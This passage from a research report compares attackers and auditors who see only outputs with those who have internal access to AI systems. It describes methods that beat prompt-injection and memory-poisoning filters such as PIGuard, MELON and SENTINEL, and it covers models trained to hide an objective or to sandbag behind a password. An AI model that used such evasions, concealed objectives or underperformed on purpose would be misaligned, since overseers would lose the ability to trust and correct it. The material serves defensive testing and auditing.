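Their clearest example resembles the two gates. The data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its boundary at each point depends on the training examples nearby, and an attacker that learns about one part of the boundary learns almost nothing about the rest. Głuch and Urbanke prove that to match a large enough share of the white-box attacker's success, the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. The share in this proof depends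 on the distance between the segments and is not fixed at half. If the learning algorithm fits a straight line instead, the attacker can locate two points on the line by repeated halving and work out the rest. The number of queries then does not depend on the size of the training set, although Głuch and Urbanke argue this informally.

Bounds of this kind can be low even for very accurate classifiers. Another theorem in the paper says that an attacker needs at least log₂(η / 3Cδ) queries, where δ is the error rate on ordinary inputs and the chance that training produces a classifier that gets any particular nearby input wrong is at most Cδ. Głuch and Urbanke cite earlier experiments on artificial data in which a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet small changes to the inputs could fool it about half the time. For that network, even with C = 1, about the most favourable value,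 the bound is only 64 queries, though a real attacker might need many more.

For the same network, they use a simplified model of its errors to prove that the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to d, the dimension of the data. They expect about d² queries to be enough, since that many numbers describe the network's boundary. The experiments used 500 dimensions, so, ignoring constants, the number needed would be between 500 and 250,000.

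### When the adversary cannot see how well it is doing

A dishonest customer usually wants refunds, not an accurate description of the gate, and loses something with every failed experiment. The customer may also be unable to tell how good a result was. Partial monitoring is the branch of learning theory that studies this problem. In each of T rounds, a learner picks an action while the environment picks a hidden outcome. Together, the action and outcome determine a loss and a feedback symbol, of which the learner sees only the symbol. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single action that would have been best over all T rounds.

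The learner resembles McFadzean's non-semantic adversaries, discussed earlier, in that the feedback symbols have no meaning in themselves. Unlike them, it has a large amount of prior knowledge, because it knows in advance which loss and which symbol go with every combination of action and outcome.

Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, completed a classification of games with finitely many actions and outcomes, apart from some degenerate cases when the outcomes are not random. There are only four possible rates at which the best achievable worst-case regret can grow:

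| Type of game | What the learner can find out | Regret grows as | Rough size at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Nothing needed, since one action is always best | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | How close rivals compare, by playing only those rivals or equally good actions | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | How all actions compare, but sometimes only by playing worse ones | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not even that | T | 1,000,000 |

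The condition for an easy game is called local observability. Two actions are neighbours if a slight change in how often each outcome occurs can make the best action switch from one to the other. The game is locally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours from the feedback it gets by playing only those two, or other actions that are equally good whenever both are best. It is globally observable if the learner can estimate every difference in loss by playing some combination of actions, however large their losses.

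A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. In an easy game, suppose two actions differ by Δ per round. The learner needs about 1/Δ² rounds to tell which is better and loses at most Δ in each, for a total of about 1/Δ. If Δ is smaller than 1/√T, the learner may never find out, but it then loses less than √T over the whole game. The worst-case loss is therefore about √T. In a hard game, the learner has to play an action it knows to be poor for n rounds, and loses about n by doing so. Its estimates are then off by about 1/√n, which adds a loss of about T/√n over the whole game. The two losses balance when n is about T^(2/3), so the total loss is also about T^(2/3).

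In the refund gate, the adversary is the learner. Its action is the amount it claims, the outcome is a cut-off that changes from day to day, and the feedback is "approved" or "declined". Bartók and colleagues analyse the same game under the name "dynamic pricing", in which a seller names a price and a buyer has a secret maximum. If the sale goes through, the loss is the gap between the price and the maximum. If it doesn't, the loss is a fixed amount. By this measure, an attacker who collects $300 on a day when the cut-off was $500 has lost $200 without finding out.

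This game is hard, and the regret grows as T^(2/3). To compare claims of $1 with claims of $3, for example, the attacker has to know how often the cut-off is exactly $1 and how often it is $2. Only a claim for $2 can separate those cases, so claiming only $1 and $3 is not enough.

The same gate, with the same observation interface, can be easy to learn for an attacker with a different goal. An attacker who cares only about the money it receives knows its payoff after every answer, because it knows what it asked for. This is a bandit game, in which regret over T rounds grows only as √T. A threat model that lists the signals but leaves the goal vague therefore isn't enough to determine how fast an adversary can learn.

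In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attacker who plants the marketing email and never sees the result would be in a hopeless game. If one wording works better against some agents and another against others, the attacker can send a million emails without learning which to prefer. A game can be hopeless even when the learner gets some feedback. In one of Bartók and colleagues' examples, the feedback separates all but two of six outcomes, and the game is still hopeless. Regret in a hopeless game is linear, which means that in the worst case the attacker cannot get better with practice. The attack may still succeed, since the first wording might work nearly every time.

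More recent work shows that poorer feedback need not change the rate. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) studies games with infinitely many outcomes in which losses and signals depend linearly on the hidden outcome. In one example, the learner sees a blend of its own loss and the average loss over all actions. The feedback becomes less informative as the learner's own share of the blend shrinks, but for any share above zero the game stays easy, and regret still grows as √T with a worse constant. The paper proves the same √T and T^(2/3) rates for its wider class of games. Without the linear structure, games may not fit the division into four classes. The paper cites a result by Tor Lattimore that games with infinitely many outcomes can have any regret exponent from ½ to 1.

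All the rates in Bartók and colleagues' classification assume that the hidden outcomes do not react to the learner. A gate that locks an account at the tenth refusal breaks this assumption, as does a defence that changes its answers when it detects an attack.

### What experiments reveal about a finite machine

A model of a system that reacts to the attacker needs memory. The simplest such model is a finite machine, which has a limited number of internal states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, Edward Moore asked what someone could discover about such a machine by feeding it inputs and watching the outputs. If two machines give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, no experiment can tell them apart, which is the observational equivalence described earlier.

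Moore also proved that there is a machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no experiment can always determine which state the machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since an experiment that answers one question can destroy the evidence for another.

A small version of the refund gate has this property. Suppose the gate holds one of three hidden notes about a customer: approve the next claim if it is small, approve it if it is large, or decline everything. After any claim, the gate replaces the note with "decline everything". If only two starting notes are possible, one well-chosen claim can show which one the gate held. But if all three are possible and the gate declines a small first claim, the original note was either "approve if large" or "decline everything", and nothing the customer does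 later can show which. Similarly, if the gate declines a large first claim, the customer can never tell whether the note was "approve if small" or "decline everything".

An attacker with a second copy of the gate in the same starting state could try the other claim on it. Resetting the system between attempts gives an attacker the same advantage, so a harness that resets automatically should list resetting among the permitted actions. Even without resets, an experimenter who has the machine's full table of states can find out which state it ends in, provided every two of its n states can be told apart. Moore showed that some experiment of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs is enough. In the example, the final note is always "decline everything".

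An outside attacker usually does not have the table, so it has to learn the machine by experiment. No finite experiment can be conclusive unless the attacker knows some limit on the machine's size, because a gate that has behaved one way for a million claims might contain a counter that changes its behaviour on the next.

In 1987, Dana Angluin showed that a learner can exactly reconstruct a machine that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others, provided it can ask two kinds of question. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes from Oxford, describes both. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and finds out whether the machine accepts it. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete machine and finds out whether the proposal is right. If not, it also receives a counterexample, a string on which the proposal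 and the real machine disagree. The number of queries grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

The code gate shows how much equivalence queries contribute. Each of the 1,024 codes can be written as ten binary digits. A machine that accepts exactly one code needs only 12 states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from 0 to 10, and one for strings that can no longer match. Yet a learner with only membership queries may need 1,023 of them, even if it knows that the machine is a code gate. A single equivalence query is enough to find the code if the learner proposes a machine that declines everything. That proposal is wrong only on the accepted code, so the counterexample must be that code.

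The gate answers only membership queries. To answer an equivalence query, someone has to compare the attacker's theory with the actual rules, which takes semantic access. An outsider can approximate this by testing its theory on random claims, but the theory that the gate declines everything would pass 1,023 out of 1,024 such tests. Counterexamples can also reach an attacker by accident. If customers post on a public forum about refunds that surprised them, an attacker who reads the forum gets some of the benefit of equivalence queries. A test harness has the same effect if it shows the adversary where its theory of the system is wrong.

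*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares six types of query, including queries about whether a proposed set lies entirely inside the target. A tester's threat model should include both the type and the number of questions the adversary can ask.

### Prior knowledge and partial success

Most of the counts so far assume that the attacker initially considers every possibility equally likely, but real attackers know more. If the shop always sets its cut-off at a multiple of $64, and the attacker knows this, there are only 16 possible values and four claims are enough to find the cut-off. Observable-only feedback does not prevent attackers from using such prior knowledge.

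How much an attacker learns from each reply also depends on its prior knowledge. For example, a language model learns more about the rules from the gate's sentence about a missing photo than a non-semantic adversary does. The value of I therefore depends on both the system and the attacker, and a value measured with a weak attacker may understate the leakage to a better-informed one.

An attacker can also succeed long before it has identified the system. Suppose half of all shops leave their gate on the factory code, and the rest choose at random among the other 1,023. An attacker who knows this still has about 6 bits of uncertainty, so it needs at least six yes-or-no queries, on average, to identify the code for certain. But if it tries the factory code first, it gets in half the time. The cut-off gate is even easier to beat, because it approves a claim for $1 whatever the cut-off is. If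 any improper payout counts as a failure, the attacker can cause one with a single $1 claim, even though the approval reveals nothing about the cut-off.

Głuch and Urbanke's bound has the same limitation, because their attacker has to cause errors across half of the vulnerable inputs. They point out that one could instead count the queries needed to attack a single given input, which is closer to what a dishonest customer wants. They modelled their definition on experiments in which attackers used queries to train a substitute classifier, and inputs that fooled the substitute often fooled the original too. An attacker who gets a good substitute from somewhere else may not need to query the real system before the attack.

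## How much weaker are attackers who see less?

Theoretical bounds don't narrow the answer much, because an attacker who can't see a signal may need a few extra queries or a million. Researchers have measured the difference by attacking the same system several times and varying what the attacker sees. The early experiments, now mostly of historical interest, used image classifiers.

### From all the scores to a single label

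An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker who has the classifier's weights (white-box access) usually makes one by calculating a gradient, which shows how the classifier's scores would change if each pixel became a little lighter or darker. The attacker shifts the pixels in the direction that moves the scores most toward a wrong label, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. Without the weights, an attacker can only estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different images and comparing their scores.

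In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how much seeing less weakens an attacker. They attacked InceptionV3, a network that labels 78% of photographs correctly on a standard test. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 5% of its range and had to make the network choose a specific wrong label, which the researchers picked at random.

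| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only result comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000. An attacker who sees only labels has no scores to compare, but they can estimate a rough score by querying many copies of the same image, each with different random noise, and counting how often the system still returns the label they want. Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 with all the scores, $119 with the top score and $6,480 with the label alone.

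The researchers let these attacks run for a very long time. Under a strict query limit, many of the attacks that needed extra queries would have failed. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes the usual practice of setting a maximum number of queries per image and counting an attack as unsuccessful after that. With a limit of one million queries, the attacker who saw only labels would have succeeded on fewer than half of the images.

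Athalye and colleagues attacked the same network with full access to its weights. They succeeded every time, even though the network had an added defence and they changed each pixel by at most about 3% of its range. Roughly speaking, hiding everything except the label lowered the success rate from 100% to 90%, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), from the group behind the InceptionV3 experiments, demonstrated a similar, successful attack on a commercial product, Google Cloud Vision, but gave no success rate. The product returned at most ten labels per image, with scores whose meaning Google did not explain, and there was no public list of the possible labels.

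A better method could also make up for poorer feedback. Ilyas and colleagues write that earlier attacks had needed millions of queries, even with all the scores. Their attacker needed about 50,000 with only the top score. Label-only attacks improved too. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), the first one took a random walk from one image towards another, and two later methods each cut the number of queries significantly. The figure of 2.7 million is therefore the number of queries an attacker needed in 2018 when the scores were hidden, and that number has fallen since.

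### When a defence spoils the gradient

Sometimes the attacker who sees less does better. Suppose an attacker can read the refund gate's fraud score, changes a claim by a dollar at a time, and keeps any change that lowers the score. If the shop starts rounding the score to the nearest hundred, a one-dollar change usually leaves it the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes help and gives up. The gate still approves almost the same claims as before, so rounding would barely affect an attacker who only watches for "approved". A tester who tried only the first attacker might wrongly conclude that rounding had made the gate more secure.

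The equivalent in neural networks is gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradient zero, wrong or random. A white-box attack that follows the gradient then fails, and the tester reports that the classifier resists attack. But images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by another method.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways to design a defence that denies attackers a useful gradient. It can include a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. It can add randomness, so that the gradient from one run misleads the attacker on the next. Or it can use such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

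Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose designers had claimed that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. Using attacks that worked around this problem, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially, succeeding against it 45% of the time. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the researchers could not disprove their designers' claims.

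One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers' white-box attack left the classifier with 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 67% when they tried images prepared on a different model, without using the defended classifier's internals. This should have worried them, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the internals and run the black-box attack, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a test shows the opposite, the tester has used a poor white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues built a better one, which reduced accuracy to 30%.

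Some designers had attributed their results to information the attacker lacked. One team thought it "particularly crucial" that the attacker could not see the random choices their defence made while classifying an image. Athalye and colleagues couldn't see those choices either, but they averaged over many possible ones and succeeded every time.

Newer defences had the same problem. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine that adjust the image or the network during classification, and found all nine less robust than reported. Croce and colleagues attacked most of them using gradients, and one defence's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 33.7%. The designers of another had reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues had full access to it but used an attack that needs only the predicted label. Accuracy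 fell to 66.6%, exactly what the underlying network achieved without the defence, which also made classification eight times slower. A tester with white-box access therefore has good reason to run label-only attacks as well.

### Playing against an opponent whose thoughts are visible

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and the attacker can be a second agent that plays against it. The attackers in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) won reliably even though they could not see inside their victims and trained for less than 3% as many steps. Some won by falling to the ground in contorted positions, which gave the victim's network unfamiliar inputs.

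Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested how much an attacker gains from seeing the victim's internal state. In a football simulation where each agent controls a team of 11, they trained four kinds of attacker against each of 20 victims. The black-box attacker saw only the pitch. The second kind also saw the probabilities of the victim's next actions and the victim's estimate of how well it was doing. The third saw the activations in the last layer of the victim's network, and the fourth saw all of these. Every attacker trained for 50 million steps.

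The three attackers with inside information finished well ahead of the black-box one. The two that saw the activations were as good after 5 million steps as the black-box attacker was after 50 million. This comparison is cleaner than most because the victims, the learning method and the number of steps stayed the same. However, the attackers received the extra information throughout play, so it could help them anticipate the victim's next move as well as find its weaknesses. The results do not show how much each contributed.

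Casper and colleagues found a smaller difference with GPT-2, an early language model. They trained eighteen attackers to make the model produce toxic text, nine of which could see its activations. Those nine learned faster, but by the end of training, at 150,000 steps, the two groups did about equally well. The "black-box" label is misleading here, because both groups could alter the activations directly and differed only in whether they could see them first. In a third experiment, on a simple simulated control task, training an agent against better-informed attackers did not clearly improve its robustness.

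### Attackers who read the replies

An attacker can learn much more from a language model's reply than from a label. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures what an attacker can learn from replies, using a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each scenario, one model, the defender, does a job such as reviewing code or extracting tasks from a meeting transcript. Another model, the attacker, controls part of the defender's input and tries to make it break a rule. The attacker has up to 15 attempts and keeps a record of its attempts, the replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender has no memory of earlier attempts. Three models each played both roles, in 945 contests.

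| Defender | Broken on first attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 attempts, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) A tester who stopped after one attempt would have thought all three models were nearly unbreakable, and the success rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt.

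Even an attacker who learns nothing has a better chance with 15 attempts than with one, so the increase alone does not prove that the replies helped. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when they could see the history and in none when they could not. The samples are small, and the true success rate without the history could be as high as about 10%, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

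The control still combines two effects, because an attacker without the history saw neither the replies nor its own earlier attempts. It may therefore have kept repeating itself. Isolating the value of the replies would require a third attacker that saw its earlier attempts but not the replies.

The defender's memory also mattered. In another experiment, an attacker succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each time, but in only 17 when the defender remembered the conversation. As with resets of a finite machine, a test that allows new sessions overstates the attacker's chances if the deployed system doesn't allow them.

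Feedback helps attackers more against some models than others. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a persuasion attack that makes one attempt without feedback succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, a full search that used the model's responses scored within one percentage point of the attack without feedback.

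### Access, adaptation and effort

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences for language models. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The increase could be because the new attackers saw more, adapted better or tried harder.

Better access explains little of the attacks' success. Only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised prompt to discourage harmful answers, faced an attack that used the model's weights. That attack followed gradients and succeeded 96% of the time. Another attack, which learned from the model's outputs and probabilities, succeeded 98% of the time.

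The weights may still be useful to an attacker, because the white-box attack may have been poor, as with masked gradients. Text can't be changed gradually the way pixels can, only by a whole word or word fragment at a time, and Nasr and colleagues describe current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable. Comparisons made with these attacks may therefore underestimate what someone with the weights could do.

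Adaptation made a much larger difference. For agents that use tools, Nasr and colleagues compared an attack that always uses the same template with an automated search that revises its attempts. The search received the agent's output, a score from a critic model and, if the defence was a filter, the filter's confidence. It could make up to 800 queries.

| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
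|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting, which marks trusted text | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

The search shows that GPT-5 Mini needs a defence and that PIGuard does not solve the problem for Gemini, whereas the fixed attack suggested the opposite in both cases. The search results also suggest that the defences provide some protection.

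The search had more attempts as well as feedback, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of adapting to feedback from the effect of trying more times. But the extra attempts seem to have had a limited effect. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and the median successful attack on undefended Gemini took only 13.

### Knowing how the defence works

An attacker who knows more about a defence beforehand can succeed much more often, even with the same feedback. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same tool action both times, MELON attributes it to a planted instruction. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about this check, and 95% of the time with a full description.

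The effect was greater in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), which studied agents that keep notes between steps in a memory that other software can write to. An attacker plants a false note implying that the agent has already carried out a safety check, so the agent skips the check. A filter called SENTINEL is designed to catch such notes by checking for a fixed list of signals, such as certain phrases and numerical claims.

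Rahman and Kim tested their own reproduction of the filter with three older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. On each model, the standard false notes worked in all 180 trials without the filter and never with it. They then wrote notes that avoided the listed signals. With GPT-4o, these worked in 295 of 300 trials without the filter and in all 300 with it. With Llama, they worked in 133 of 300 either way. Testing only the standard notes would have made the filter look perfect, even though it gave no protection against the reworded ones.

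To check that they had not picked lucky wordings, they gave the list to a language model and had it write its own notes. After each attempt, that model learned whether the filter had caught the note or the agent had not believed it. Again, the filter made no difference to the success rate on any of the three models.

This attacker had both the list and the feedback, but the feedback cannot explain its first successes. On every model, at least one note in its first batch of eight worked, before the attacker had received any feedback. The list may not have been essential either, since many of the successful notes were ordinary sentences, but Rahman and Kim did not test an attacker who reworded the notes without seeing the list. The feedback also went beyond their threat model, in which the attacker cannot observe what the agent does.

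Knowing about a defence helps an attacker only if they can act on that knowledge. Rahman and Kim's own defence ignores the wording of a note and looks for the safety check in a log that only the agent's trusted code can write to. The reworded notes failed against it in all 300 trials on each model, and attacks designed specifically for it also failed.

### What else changes along with the feedback

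The number of calls an attacker is allowed can determine whether a test shows any benefit from reading the target model's replies. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks, each given the same number of calls. One was a tree search that used the model's replies to improve its prompts. Another, blind resampling, tried random variations of the same request until one worked. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the search had the higher success rate after 5 calls, 60.5% to 43.5%. After 100 calls, blind resampling was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%.

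Whether learning from replies helps also depends on the target. After 100 calls, the search had succeeded on 85.0% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 54.5% for blind resampling. Against OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, blind resampling did better, succeeding on 92.0% of requests to one and 71.0% to the other, compared with 58.0% and 22.5% for the search. Another attack that learns from replies also did badly against these models, possibly, He and colleagues suggest, because the models' refusals are too uniform to learn from. The attacker had the same problem at the code gate.

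In these tests, though, a small and fairly old model interpreted the replies. A more capable attacker might have learned more from them. The benchmark from Jain and colleagues shows how much the attacker's skill can matter. As attackers, all three models received the same kinds of feedback and up to 15 attempts, but Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of contests, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. In the experiment on the value of history, Opus achieved 11 of the 13 successes, although it played only half of the contests. Differences in willingness may explain part of these gaps, because a model that refuses to write an attack also counts as a weak attacker.

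The comparison is even harder when the attackers are people. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who could see the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know which defences were in use. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search. The participants therefore did so well collectively largely because many people were trying independently. The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think that several runs would have improved its results.

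Prior knowledge can differ even between attacks in the same paper. The learning attack that beat the gradient attack on RPO by two percentage points had also been given the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The difference could be due to that knowledge, a better method or chance, so it is weak evidence of how much access to the weights helps an attacker.

An attack's result depends on its settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best single configuration for each of two attack types missed prompts that other configurations could exploit. If a tester tunes an attack to use detailed scores and then runs it with the same settings on bare replies, losing the scores will seem to weaken the attack more than it does. To compare feedback levels fairly, the tester has to tune the attack separately for each level, with equal effort.

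## What do auditors miss when they see only outputs?

An attacker needs one input that makes a system fail, and can usually tell when it has found one. An auditor judges whether a system meets some standard, which often means looking for a hidden property, such as a bias against certain customers or an ability that the system conceals. A single output is rarely enough to establish whether the system has such a property.

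Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the refund gate discriminates by postcode. A dishonest customer can stop after receiving a payout, but the regulator's auditor can't tell from a declined claim whether the postcode affected the decision. To find out, the auditor has to submit many pairs of claims that differ only in postcode. The auditor also has to think of testing postcodes in the first place, because the outputs don't show which rule the gate applied. If the gate discriminates only on claims above $400 in December, an auditor who tests small claims in June will miss it.

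Auditors also risk accusing an innocent shop if their theory of the gate is wrong, whereas an attacker with a wrong theory only wastes a few claims. Auditors therefore have to rule out harmless explanations, and outputs may not be enough for that. With semantic access, an auditor could search the gate's rules for the word "postcode". A neural network has no readable list of rules, so the benefit of looking inside one depends on how well the auditor's tools can interpret it.

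### The case against querying alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that auditors need more than outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to pick the ones they think matter. They therefore tend to miss failures that ordinary tests don't cause, such as backdoors, which are planted behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Some backdoors provably can't be found with any practical number of queries.

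An auditor who sees only outputs also can't examine a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter, and so doesn't know what the model would do if someone got past the filter.

Audit results can also mislead because they depend on which queries the auditor chose. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the tests can make this worse by correcting the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

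Auditors who see only outputs also struggle to explain why a system made a decision. Some laws entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision, but a language model's account of its own decision often does not match the process that produced it. Auditors can instead vary the input and watch how the output changes, but this often fails to identify the real cause.

The last objection is that output-only audits give developers little help in fixing the problems they find. The developer gets a list of bad examples and can do little except train the model to answer them differently, which may leave the underlying problem in place. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

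Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is one of their examples of where inside access would help. An auditor worried that a model panders to users' politics could compare its replies to conservative and liberal users. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could also check whether that activity reveals which kind of user the model is talking to. If it doesn't, the model has no basis for treating them differently. This would be much stronger evidence than even-handed replies, although the auditor may find nothing just because the detector is poor.

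Auditors with inside access can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further to see whether a dormant ability comes back. They can run stronger attacks, at least on image classifiers, though Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with these.

They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. In this report's terms, that is prior knowledge, which auditors can use to decide where to look. For instance, knowing that an unrepresentative group of people had rated a model's answers would suggest which biases to test for.

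### Giving access without giving away the model

Developers worry about leaks, but Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can use nearly every white-box method without being able to copy the model. They call this "de facto white-box" access.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search automatically for failures |
| Grey-box | The same, guided by internal information such as output probabilities |
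| De facto white-box | Also follow gradients, study activations and fine-tune, but not copy the weights |
| White-box | All of this, and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Review data, methods, code and internal test results |

Developers can use a technical approach called structured access to show auditors more than outputs, through interfaces like those that Charnock and colleagues describe. In one version, the auditor gets full access to a mock model and mock data, develops tests on them, and sends the tests to the developer to run on the real model and data. Such interfaces are hard to design because some innocent-looking combinations of weights and activations might allow someone to reconstruct the model, even though a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be of much use to a thief. The paper therefore suggests a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

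One physical safeguard is to have auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar at nuclear sites, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The legal protections would resemble those in financial auditing, where auditors sign confidentiality agreements and the law restricts conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues say that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire those employees.

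### The case for queries as a minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access, but mostly against different alternatives: access to the training data, the training procedure, or a model's "skeleton" (its structure without the weights). Each can reveal useful information. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", and the company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula might have asked about the weighting earlier.

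But an auditor cannot learn from any of the three what the finished system does, since the same data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently. Querying the finished model does show this, and Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should always have at least that access.

They also credit black-box access with exposing few trade secrets and letting auditors test situations that haven't arisen yet, including before release. The same audit works on systems with different internals, so regulators can standardise it and repeat it cheaply. Such audits also work better on AI than on people. A hiring manager who knows about an audit can pretend to have different preferences, whereas an auditor can query a hiring program thousands of times and, they argue, rely on the answers.

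These are good reasons to insist on queries, but only some of them justify relying on queries alone. An auditor with the weights can also query the finished model, as Cen and Alur acknowledge when they rank access to the weights as strictly stronger. Black-box access is preferable to white-box access mainly because it is cheaper, more uniform and less revealing. Cen and Alur also concede that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and intent matters in much of American law.

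To decide how much further access an auditor needs, they treat the audit as a statistical test of a presumption, which stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. If the law presumes that the refund gate is fair, the auditor has to produce evidence of bias. The burden shifts to the shop if the law presumes bias, and the shop will probably have to open up its rules to provide evidence of fairness. Casper and colleagues would start with more access than this, but both papers allow for audits that go beyond queries.

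### Four teams and one planted objective

Researchers can test how much access helps auditors by planting a hidden property in a model and asking people who don't know about it to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to score highly with its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, by exploiting a list of made-up quirks. One supposed quirk was that the reward model gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the language model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained the language model not to reveal this objective.

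Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used attacks on the model's behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

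The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so this result supports Casper and colleagues less strongly than it appears to. The training data included documents that described the quirks, so a team that found the right documents had more or less found the answer. The exercise doesn't show how a team with the weights but no data would have done. Only one team was restricted to queries, so skill and luck could also explain part of the difference.

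### Models trained to hide an ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners, gave auditors a harder job. It studied models that sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave models distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A blue team then had to say which models were sandbagging.

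In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes (simple detectors trained to recognise deception in a model's activations). It classified one of the five models correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest ones.

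Auditing with transcripts and prompts failed largely because the red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers. An auditor without the password sees only what a weaker model would produce, so nothing in the answers suggests concealment. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. However, the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team found the results hard to trust.

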